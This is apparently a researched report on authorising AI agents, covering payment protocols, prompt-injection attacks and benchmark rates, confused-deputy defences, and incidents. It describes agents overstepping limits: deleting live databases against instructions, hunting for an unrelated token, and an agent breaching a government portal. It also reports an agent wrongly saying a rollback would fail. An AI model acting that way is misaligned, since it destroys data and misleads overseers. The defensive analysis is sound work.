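Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary software enforce the user's limit and that the trusted surface display the exact maximum. The trusted surface should also refuse a maximum higher than the user asked for. To do that, it needs the user's figure of $50, so someone still has to convert the request into a number that the merchant can't influence.

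Other demonstrations attacked different parts of the system:

- An attacker directs the agent to a false address that differs from the real one by a single character. The agent falls back to version 0.1 and loses the newer protections against reuse.
- A thief with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent, which reports that the payment is low-risk and that the cardholder has already passed an extra security check. The payment companies believe it.
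- Several merchants share a credential provider that doesn't keep their records apart. One merchant obtains payment tokens belonging to another's customers.

These attacks show what can go wrong, but not how often it would. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own and gave it the weaknesses each attack needs, which a careful company's system might not have. The severity ratings do appear consistent. When eight outside experts rated a sample of the threats, their answers led to the same severity level in 111 of 120 cases. The researchers scored reuse of a mandate between 6.3 and 6.7 out of 10, just below the high-risk threshold of 7.

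They also built a scanner for such weaknesses, which detected 14 of the 18 they tested. The four it missed were all ways of manipulating agents before anyone signs a mandate.

An earlier red-team study by Debi and colleagues, which Aviv and colleagues summarise, tested an AP2-style shopping agent under version 0.1. It found that malicious text in product content could change how the agent ranked products and make it leak the user's data, despite the signed mandates. The mandates' limits would still cap what the user could lose on a purchase, but they wouldn't stop the agent from choosing a worse product at an acceptable price.

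### Delegation and disputes

AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. In the flight example, the user's agent could hold a mandate for an economy ticket, but the specification doesn't define how to pass it to the booking agency's agent. Companies would have to add their own method.

It does explain how to check the evidence in a dispute. An investigator verifies both mandates, recalculates the hash of the merchant's order and confirms that the receipts match. If these checks pass, the records show what the user approved and what each company saw.

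The specification doesn't cover how to resolve the dispute, how long companies must keep the records, or how an investigator obtains them. The bank may have the payment mandate, which shows $199 going to Demo Merchant, but it needs the checkout mandate to learn what the user approved buying. Only the merchant and the shopping agent are sure to have the checkout mandate, and both may have an interest in the outcome. The specification notes that an automatic way to request it would be very useful, but doesn't define one.

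Even a complete set of records may not identify the company responsible. If the agent buys through an online marketplace, the signed records may name only the marketplace. Aviv and colleagues point out that this can hide the seller that set the terms, charged the fees or sent the wrong item.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO working groups

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent with Google in March 2026. It links the cardholder's identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record. Mastercard designed it to work with AP2, other agent protocols and other payment networks, and published the specification and sample software for anyone to use. AP2 defines each party's role in a purchase, while Verifiable Intent focuses on the record that proves the user's permission.

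The user confirms their intent with a biometric check before the agent can complete a purchase. The merchant, the card issuer and anyone resolving a dispute then receive only the details they need. The FIDO Alliance says that no single participant sees the full record. This protects privacy, but someone has to combine the parts after a complaint.

Fourez presents the result as a clear audit trail that would settle disputes quickly and fairly. This is Mastercard's description of its own product, and it is more a goal than an established outcome. The record can show what the user approved, but if the agent misunderstood the request and the user approved the mistake, the record will show the mistake as the user's intent.

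Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, whose standards Verifiable Intent also uses. According to AP2's website, FIDO's Agentic Authentication and Payments Technical Working Groups will continue the work. An industry body may be better able than Google to get competing banks, shops and agent providers to accept one format. It could also decide whether payment companies must enforce single use, a choice version 0.2 leaves to them.

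### Payments without a card network

Agents can also pay without cards. The x402 protocol, named after the web's "Payment Required" status code, lets a program pay for data or a service with digital currency as part of an ordinary web request. The server replies to the request with a price, and the agent sends back a signed payment. A service called a facilitator checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, and the server then supplies what the agent requested.

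The signature shows that the payment came from someone who controls the digital wallet, but not whether the wallet's owner wanted the purchase or had set a limit on it. A company could combine x402 with AP2 mandates, and AP2's documentation includes a sample that does this for a purchase made while the user is away.

| | Who can check the user's permission | How the user might get their money back |
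|---|---|---|
| AP2 with a card | The merchant checks the items, and the payment companies check the amount and payee | A refund from the merchant or a card dispute |
| Verifiable Intent with a card | The merchant and the card issuer each check the details they receive | A refund from the merchant or a card dispute |
| x402 alone | The seller can check the wallet's signature, but not the owner's instructions | Usually only a refund from the seller |

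A card issuer can reverse a charge under the network's rules, but that doesn't settle whether it should when an agent exceeds its instructions. A blockchain payment has no card issuer, so a buyer who regrets a completed payment generally needs the seller's cooperation to get the money back. This matters more for a $199 pair of sneakers than for a few cents' worth of data.

Sellers face risks too. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes an attack in which a buyer pays once and sends the same proof of payment several times. Even if the blockchain allows only one transfer, a server that doesn't record which proofs it has already accepted will supply the service each time. *APEX* (2026), a proposed system for agents that pay for API access, deals with this by marking each payment token as used, so a copied token fails even if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired.

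### Approving every purchase or setting limits in advance

OpenAI kept a person involved in each purchase when it launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet is available first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that agents can pay without seeing the user's card details and that every purchase requires a security check.

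With ChatGPT Wallet, the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, they see the items, the total and the chosen card, and approve with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what they authorised. The card network then supplies a substitute card number, security code and expiry date, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details.

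This could have prevented Fowler's egg purchase, because the network supplies the substitute card only after the user has seen the total and approved it. However, the check covers only payments through the wallet, so an agent with access to a shopping account that has a saved card, as Operator had, could still bypass it.

The substitute details work like an ordinary card, so shops can accept them with their existing systems. However, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) warns that shops' fraud filters may block these purchases, and *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) notes that some retailers ban agents.

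Five months earlier, Visa and OpenAI had announced a plan that would give agents more freedom. Users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent could use and decide when it needed approval. Within those limits, the agent could eventually buy without a manual checkout each time, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. It would also tie the substitute card details to a specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. In June, the companies had no launch date or price for the service.

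| | ChatGPT Wallet at launch | Visa's June 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The items, total and card for every purchase | Limits in advance, with further approval where the user requires it |
| What the user gains | A chance to catch a mistake before paying | Purchases at any time, such as when a price drops overnight |
| What the user gives up | The agent can't finish a purchase until they respond | They may discover a mistake only after the agent has paid |

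Checking each purchase is safer as long as people read the screen. They probably will if an agent makes one purchase a week, but at twenty a day they may start approving by reflex, as South's white paper predicts for other kinds of permission. A preset limit avoids the interruptions but allows any purchase within the limit. A $100 monthly cap at a grocery store wouldn't stop an agent from spending $31.43 on a dozen eggs.

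OpenAI plans to eventually let users authorize agents to buy within preset spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). The wallet's first users still have to approve every purchase. When agents can buy within preset limits, the wallet will have the problems that AP2 has with open mandates, including how to turn a request into limits and how to track what the agent has already spent.

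OpenAI's previous shopping service, Instant Checkout, is a reason for caution about demand. It charged merchants 4% of each sale, and few joined. OpenAI closed it in March 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

The large numbers in these announcements describe potential customers and shops, not how many purchases agents make or how much they spend. Visa's figure of more than 175 million merchant locations counts places that accept its cards, and OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users include people who have never asked ChatGPT to buy anything.

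## Valid permission used for the wrong purpose

A token or mandate shows what an agent is allowed to do, but the agent can still use that permission for the wrong person. Security engineers call a program with legitimate authority a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to act for them. The name comes from an incident in the late 1970s that did not involve AI.

### The compiler that erased the billing records

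*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run.

1. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so engineers gave it permission to write to files there.
2. The company stored its billing records in the same directory.
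3. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, found that it could, and let it overwrite the records.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which one it was using.

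The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became dangerous when engineers later gave it the extra permission. A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update for every new sensitive file, and some customers had good reasons to write to that directory. Engineers added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

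Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

### From a file name to a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent that can read and send email to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, tells the agent to forward an invoice to another address. If the agent complies, the mail service accepts the agent's token and sends the invoice. The stranger has used prompt injection to make the agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

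An agent is harder to protect than the compiler. The customer could only choose where the compiler's output went, whereas a stranger who sends an email can propose anything the agent is able to do. The model also receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one stream of words, with no reliable marker of which words have authority. Anthropic points out that any web page, advertisement or embedded document could contain malicious instructions for an agent in a browser.

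Capabilities help if the task needs few permissions. An agent that can only read email can't forward an invoice. But an agent that books travel has to read strangers' web pages and spend money in the same task.

Users may not notice the attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) defines a covert success as an injected action that leaves no visible trace in the agent's final reply. Covert success depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's instruction. An attack designed to make agents do this had the highest covert success rate on all four models tested. The tests covered only single exchanges, so users might notice something in a longer conversation.

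### Three causes that look the same to the shop

Prompt injection is only one reason an agent might order a shirt its user told it not to buy. The agent might also misread the request, or correctly identify the limit and order the shirt anyway.

| Cause | What happened | Where an investigator might find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Text on a product page told the agent to place an order | The page as the agent received it |
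| Honest misreading | The agent interpreted "find me a shirt" as a request to buy one | The user's words and the agent's summary of the task |
| Knowingly exceeding instructions | The agent's working notes mention the ban on buying, and it orders anyway | The notes and the list of actions it took |

In every case, the shop receives the same order with the same valid token. A signature on the request would also be valid, because the real agent sent it. Most of the evidence that distinguishes the causes belongs to the agent's provider, if anyone kept it.

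Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, express the problem in logical notation. If A is an agent, U is its user, κ is a permission and q is one specific request, then

AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

Delegate(U, A, κ) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

Knowing who an agent is, or that the user gave it a general permission, doesn't establish that a particular request is authorised. One proposal is a cryptographic proof that ties together the agent, the exact request, the circumstances and a policy that the request satisfies. The prototype leaves out the circumstances.

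Even a complete version would prove only that the request satisfied the policy. If the policy allowed shirts under $30, the proof would be valid for all three causes.

It isn't always clear whether an agent has misread a request or exceeded it. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes giving Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of a web page with an unwanted scrollbar and telling it to look for the cause in the software's dependencies. When he returned to his computer a few minutes later, he saw the agent open a browser window and go to the page. He hadn't told it to use a browser and had thought it couldn't control one, but he hadn't told it not to either, so a record of his instructions wouldn't be enough to determine whether it had exceeded his request.

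### How often agents follow injected instructions

AI developers now publish test results for prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder reports those for the later Claude Opus 5. The research benchmarks *INFUSE* (2026) and *LivePI* (2026) cover models from several companies.

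| Test | Design | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts in a restricted environment, without extra safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | One attempt, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | Up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
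| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| *INFUSE* | 21,532 runs without defences, across several model families | 19.6% on average |
| *LivePI*, email | Several models | 2% to 20%, depending on the model |

The security firm Gray Swan runs a public competition in which people look for attacks on leading models. It built the competition with partners including the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the scenarios include stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments.

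An attacker can try many versions of an instruction, and only one has to work. Attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent with the same chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have worked. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios resisted almost every version while others failed after a few.

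The February figures are already out of date. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest improvements over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browsing. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

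Attacks could still succeed even though none did in the 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Real attacks aren't a random sample, because attackers look for the ones that work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

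An attack's success also depends on where the agent finds the attacker's instructions. In *LivePI*, instructions in group chats succeeded against every model tested. Instructions on Gist, a site for sharing snippets of text and code, failed against four models and succeeded 20% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*INFUSE* found that newer or more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Its average compromise rate depends partly on the counting method. An AI judge classified 19.6% of runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check found 15.4%.

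The best recent results are encouraging for someone choosing an agent, but they don't help a shop much, because the shop usually can't tell which model sent an order, what safeguards the model had or what it had read.

### Checking each action outside the model

One defence is to let ordinary software decide whether each action may go ahead:

1. The model proposes an action, such as emailing a file to Bob.
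2. The software intercepts the proposal before it reaches the mail service.
3. It compares the details, such as the recipient and the file, with a written policy.
4. It allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

An injected instruction can change what the model proposes but not the policy. The policy also protects against misreadings by the model, because the software applies it regardless of why the model proposed the action.

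Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that work this way. Progent checks the details of each tool call and requires approval to broaden the policy. ceLLMate intercepts a browser's requests, and its policies can cover actions such as making a purchase, so it could stop an agent that buys something by clicking buttons on a website. ZTAC identifies the exact object an agent is trying to use and checks again at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

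Software that checks only the agent's tool calls can miss what a tool does internally, such as sending a document to another company for processing.

Somebody also has to write the policy, and the systems assign this work differently:

| Who supplies the policy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or organisation writes rules | AgentSpec runs a rule whenever a certain event occurs | The rules cover only situations that someone anticipated |
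| Software drafts rules from the task | Conseca uses only sources that someone has designated as trusted | The draft may misstate what the user wants |
| The user sets preferences | Janus applies standing rules and may ask the user about other actions | The user has to answer questions |
| The application's developer describes its operations | AC4A uses these descriptions to work out which permissions a call needs | A wrong description leads to a wrong decision |

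Another system, Task Shield, checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang point out that this tests relevance, not permission. Sending a draft report to an outside expert might improve the report, but the user may not have agreed to share it.

These checks can also stop legitimate work. Zhou and Zhang note that controls stricter than the policy enforce its restrictions but block some useful actions it allows. A harmful action that the policy permits will still go through.

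Agents can avoid some blocked actions by planning around their permissions. Suppose an agent could prepare a report on the user's computer or send the data to an outside analysis service. If both methods are good enough, it should choose one that needs only the permissions it already has. Zhou and Zhang write this condition as

A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs and G is the set that the user has granted. The local plan might satisfy the condition when the outside service doesn't. If no plan satisfies it, the agent can ask for a specific extra permission or offer a more limited result.

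### Keeping track of where data came from

CaMeL, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, separates planning from the processing of untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's address in an email and send the client the meeting notes. In simplified form, CaMeL works like this:

1. One model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. Another model reads the email and extracts the address. It can't call any tools.
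3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before sending the notes, the software checks whether the policy allows this data to go to an address from this source.

If the email also contains an instruction to buy gift cards, the agent doesn't buy them, because the plan contains no purchase and the model that reads the email can't add one. Like Hardy's capabilities, this design separates the user's authority from text that a stranger supplied.

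The email can still contain a false address, so the policy must specify which sources may determine a recipient. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that settles a choice the user has already allowed and information that would expand the agent's authority. The agent may take an approved recipient's address from a trusted directory. An instruction in a document to copy in someone else would add a new recipient, so it requires approval.

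Limiting the form of the data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a program reads a document to find out whether a confidential draft is approved for release, and accepts only "yes" or "no". A malicious document can still produce a "yes", and that one word may be enough to release the draft. The program has to check whether the document's author had authority to approve the release.

Separating plans from data makes some useful tasks harder. For example, if a user asks an agent to do everything on a list their manager wrote, the agent has to take instructions from the document it reads. The user could authorise this in advance for a limited set of actions, but somebody has to define that set. The labels recording where data came from also have to stay accurate when an agent summarises the data or passes it to another agent.

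CaMeL's separation doesn't prevent the planning model from misinterpreting the user's request. If that happens, the software will run the wrong plan unless the policy forbids one of its steps.

### Can a credential prove intent?

Otsuka and colleagues argue that cryptographic evidence can't show that an agent is pursuing its principal's goals. Suppose prompt injection leads an agent to steal records from a database it has permission to use. Secure hardware can still prove that the agent's software is unmodified, and a zero-knowledge proof can still confirm that the agent had access to the database, but neither reveals the attack.

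They call the underlying mistake a category error because a valid proof of permission doesn't show why the agent used it. The agent's identity doesn't change when an attacker takes control, so a service that checks only credentials will continue to accept its requests.

Some methods check more than credentials. Agent Behavioral Contracts set rules for what an agent may do and can detect violations while it runs, but an agent with a harmful goal can pass if each of its actions follows the rules. Another, SVIP, uses a model's internal calculations to verify which model produced an answer, but it can't detect whether malicious text influenced those calculations.

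Otsuka and colleagues are right about what these proofs show. However, a service can prevent many harms without knowing why an agent requested something:

| User's instruction | What the agent does | Would a precise limit stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a shirt, but don't buy it | Orders the shirt | Yes, if the shop enforces a ban on purchases |
| Send the report to Alice | Sends it to Bob | Yes, if the mail service checks the recipient |
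| Buy one ticket | Buys two through different agents | Yes, if the agents or sellers share a count |
| Delete files we no longer need | Deletes a file that someone needs | Only if someone has listed the protected files |
| Buy the best shirt for less than $30 | Buys a poor one that a seller's hidden text recommended | No, because the purchase is within the limit |
| Send Alice an accurate summary | Sends her one that leaves out a crucial fact | No, because the recipient and the action are correct |

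A limit on purchases, recipients or files works against all three causes. Similarly, a bank can't prove that a clerk has good motives, but it can cap how much the clerk may transfer and require a second person to approve anything larger.

Limits can't replace judgement about the quality of the agent's work. A rule can check that a shirt costs less than $30, but it can't easily check that the shirt is the best choice or reliably detect a misleading summary. For these harms, a user might need to review the result, or the service could make the action easy to reverse. Otsuka and colleagues recommend putting human checks at the most important decisions, although too many checks would slow agents down.

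An attacker can cause harm without exceeding an agent's permissions. If an agent is allowed to send any company document to Alice, an attacker who has taken over her mailbox can get the agent to send confidential documents there. A narrower rule could list the documents the agent may send, but the user would have to know in advance which ones the task requires.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. One of the company's own AI tools was part of the attack. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the sequence from Binance's incident report:

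1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had learned about his role and his colleagues.
2. In September, the attackers invited a second engineer to a fake job interview. He downloaded a test assignment that contained malicious code.
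3. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third one. On the first engineer's machine they found a token that allowed them to deploy software.
4. On 29 October, they logged in to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a program and ran a malicious script.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the script targeted the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, the attackers had taken 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets, and then they took other currencies. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the accusation.

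Observers disagree about how much AI mattered. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the use of Binance's own tool the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the fake recruiter, malicious files, reused credentials and overly broad deployment permission were all familiar methods, and that "none of it required a model". Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls.

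*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) puts more weight on employees' use of AI to write software, and its headline overstates that role. The first engineer clicked the advertisement while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Advertising that tool helped the attackers choose their targets, but a malicious advertisement for any other developer tool could have had the same effect.

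Security experts cited in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This is compatible with Segal's view, since attackers may use AI for work they could do without it. In Muncaster's article, Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra argues instead for ordinary controls, saying that companies should restrict what employees can download and run on their work computers.

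The internal AI tool probably mattered, because it let the attackers move from one engineer's computer to two others. In June, Binance had contained a similar infection by replacing a single machine. But the attackers spent five months on the operation and might have found another route. Muncaster and Constantin don't explain how the tool gave them access. The attackers may have tricked it with injected instructions, which would make it a confused deputy, or they may have used it through the second engineer's account.

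The theft also depended on the deployment token and the wallets' signing service. Binance could have required a second person to approve new software that could reach the service, or capped how much each wallet could send within a few minutes. Either control could have stopped or reduced the theft even if nobody detected the attackers' intentions, provided the stolen credentials couldn't override it. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, replaced the affected credentials and strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service.

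## Agents acting on cloud systems and public infrastructure

Banks can cap or refund an agent's purchases, but these protections don't work for a command that deletes a database, because the command has no price to check against a limit and a bank can't restore the data. The data can be recovered only if a copy exists somewhere the command couldn't reach. The loss may also fall on people who never dealt with the agent, such as customers whose bookings were in the database.

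Cloud permissions are also often broader than payment permissions. A checkout token usually works at one shop, but a single token from a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers, storage and databases) may give access to everything a business runs with that provider, including its backups.

### From an engineer's terminal to a deleted database

Suppose an engineer, Maria, asks a coding agent to remove an old test database. The agent works in the terminal on her computer, where she has already logged in to Amazon Web Services (AWS). It confuses two names and issues this command:

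```text
aws rds delete-db-instance \
  --db-instance-identifier orders-prod \
  --skip-final-snapshot
```

The name "orders-prod" belongs to the live database, and the last option tells AWS not to save a copy first. The command then goes through five steps:

1. The agent's software runs the command at once or asks Maria first, depending on her settings.
2. The AWS command-line tool finds Maria's credential on the computer and uses it to sign the request.
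3. AWS checks the signature, identifies Maria and reads the policies that apply to her. It refuses the request unless a policy allows the deletion and no policy forbids it.
4. The database service checks whether anyone has switched on deletion protection for this database. If nobody has, it starts deleting, and by default it removes the automatic backups as well.
5. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records the request.

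AWS doesn't require Maria to confirm the deletion, because programs make most API requests. Many companies have scripts that create and delete test databases all day, and these would stop working if a person had to confirm each deletion.

A simplified log entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-12T14:03:22Z",
  "eventName": "DeleteDBInstance",
  "userIdentity": { "type": "IAMUser", "userName": "maria" },
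  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.8",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2",
  "requestParameters": {
    "dBInstanceIdentifier": "orders-prod",
    "skipFinalSnapshot": true
  }
}
```

The entry shows what happened, when, from which address and with whose credential. It would look the same if Maria had typed the command herself. The "userAgent" field names the command-line tool, but it is as easy to fake as a User-Agent header on the web. Only the agent's conversation history shows that Maria asked it to remove a test database.

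### Telling the agent from the engineer

A company can make the log more informative by giving the agent its own identity. In AWS, this can be a role, an identity that a person or program takes on for a limited time. The company can also require each session to carry a "source identity" that nobody can change until the session ends. The log would then show that the role "coding-agent" deleted the database in a session that Maria started.

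The three largest cloud providers document several ways to do this:

| Provider | How a company can identify an agent | What the logs can then show |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | A separate role with a source identity | The agent's role and the person behind the session |
| Microsoft | Entra Agent ID, a type of identity made for agents, with a named human sponsor | Sign-ins by agents, separately from those by people |
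| Google Cloud | An identity based on SPIFFE for each agent on Google's hosting platform | The agent, and also the user if the agent acts on a user's behalf |

AWS also labels requests that arrive through the MCP servers it manages, and a company can use those labels in its policies. For example, the company could let Maria delete databases but refuse the same request when it comes through one of those servers. However, an agent with terminal access can run the ordinary command instead, and that request carries no label.

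The other providers' methods have a similar weakness, because they identify only agents that a company has set up to use them.

None of these identities includes the instruction, but a company can turn part of it into a rule that AWS can enforce. It could give the agent's session the tag "test" and allow the session to delete only databases with the same tag. AWS would then refuse to delete "orders-prod", whether the agent had misread the name or followed an attacker's text. This works only if somebody tags every database correctly and the agent doesn't have permission to change the tags.

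### Three deleted databases

**Replit.** In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

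Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also worked on a planning mode that lets users discuss changes without the agent making any.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a community for people learning data skills, published an account of his own mistake in early 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that keeps a list of a company's cloud resources and creates or deletes them as instructed.

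The list was missing from Grigorev's new computer, so the agent created duplicate resources. While cleaning them up, it loaded an older list, which included his live course platform, and proposed destroying everything on that list. Grigorev let it continue because he thought it would delete only the duplicates. The command deleted the platform's database, including about 1.9 million rows of course answers, and its automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it about a day later.

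**PocketOS.** In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that an agent had deleted the company's live data in nine seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file.

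Someone at PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it also let its holder delete volumes across the account. A single API call removed the live data and the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that the agent had used a fully permissioned token and said it had called an older part of the API, which lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions from its dashboard. Railway restored the data and added the delay to that part of the API.

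All three customers got their data back, but Grigorev and Crane needed copies that only their providers could reach, which customers can't count on. These are cases that the people involved chose to publicise, so they don't show how often agents delete live data.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case involved no borrowed credential. The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website that produces reports on the use of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and on spending on medicines. Services Australia, a government agency, runs it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament:

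| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent gains access to the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

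OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, "without a private account or password". The model used this to list files, read parts of internal program files and settings, and create a small test file on the server, which it then read back.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent accessed non-public files without authorisation after the portal repeatedly refused its requests. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, questions whether the agent needed to break in. The portal's archived code sent anyone who used the statistics service to a guest address that required no login. The same code published internal file paths, and the portal had long created temporary image files whenever a visitor asked for a chart. These paths and images could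 be the file names and written files that Albanese mentioned.

The archived code explains why the agent needed no password. It doesn't fully explain OpenAI's email, which describes making the server carry out instructions and creating a test file. Services Australia also later confirmed a vulnerability. Both accounts could be correct if the agent entered through the guest address and then exploited a flaw behind it. The agent's activity logs would help settle this, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote in late September.

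Other evidence makes it less likely that the agent only followed the site's directions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that agents it linked to OpenAI had used recognised attack techniques against the websites of three other organisations in May and June. One technique was SQL injection, in which a visitor enters database commands where a site expects ordinary text. According to Transluce, the agents were doing mundane data retrieval unrelated to cybersecurity.

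OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects minor. The finding about patient records is OpenAI's own, and it covers only what the agent accessed, not everything the flaw might have exposed.

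OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It notified Services Australia 83 days after the breach and four weeks after its own security team had documented the incident. It emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message waited almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

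OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate.

The review also criticised the government's own procedures. Officials had designed and tested them for malicious attacks and were unsure whether an incident like this was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. PM&C recommended that the government consider making AI incident reporting compulsory, with deadlines. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

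### Missing verification and ordinary mistakes

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the task | Lemkin, who had forbidden further changes | Grigorev, who let the command run | PocketOS, for work in a test environment | OpenAI, for research on medical spending |
| What the credential allowed | Changes to the live database | Deletion of the whole platform | Deletion of any volume in the account | The agent used no account or password |
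| What the receiving system could verify | That Replit's own agent was working on Lemkin's project | That the request came with a valid credential | That the token was valid | Little beyond technical traces such as an IP address |
| Whether anyone could reverse the harm | Yes, with a rollback | Yes, with help from AWS | Yes, with help from Railway | No, because nobody can undo the disclosure of files |
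| What would have stopped it | Separate test and live databases | Deletion protection that the agent couldn't switch off | A token limited to web domains | Repairing the flaw, or limiting the agent's internet access |

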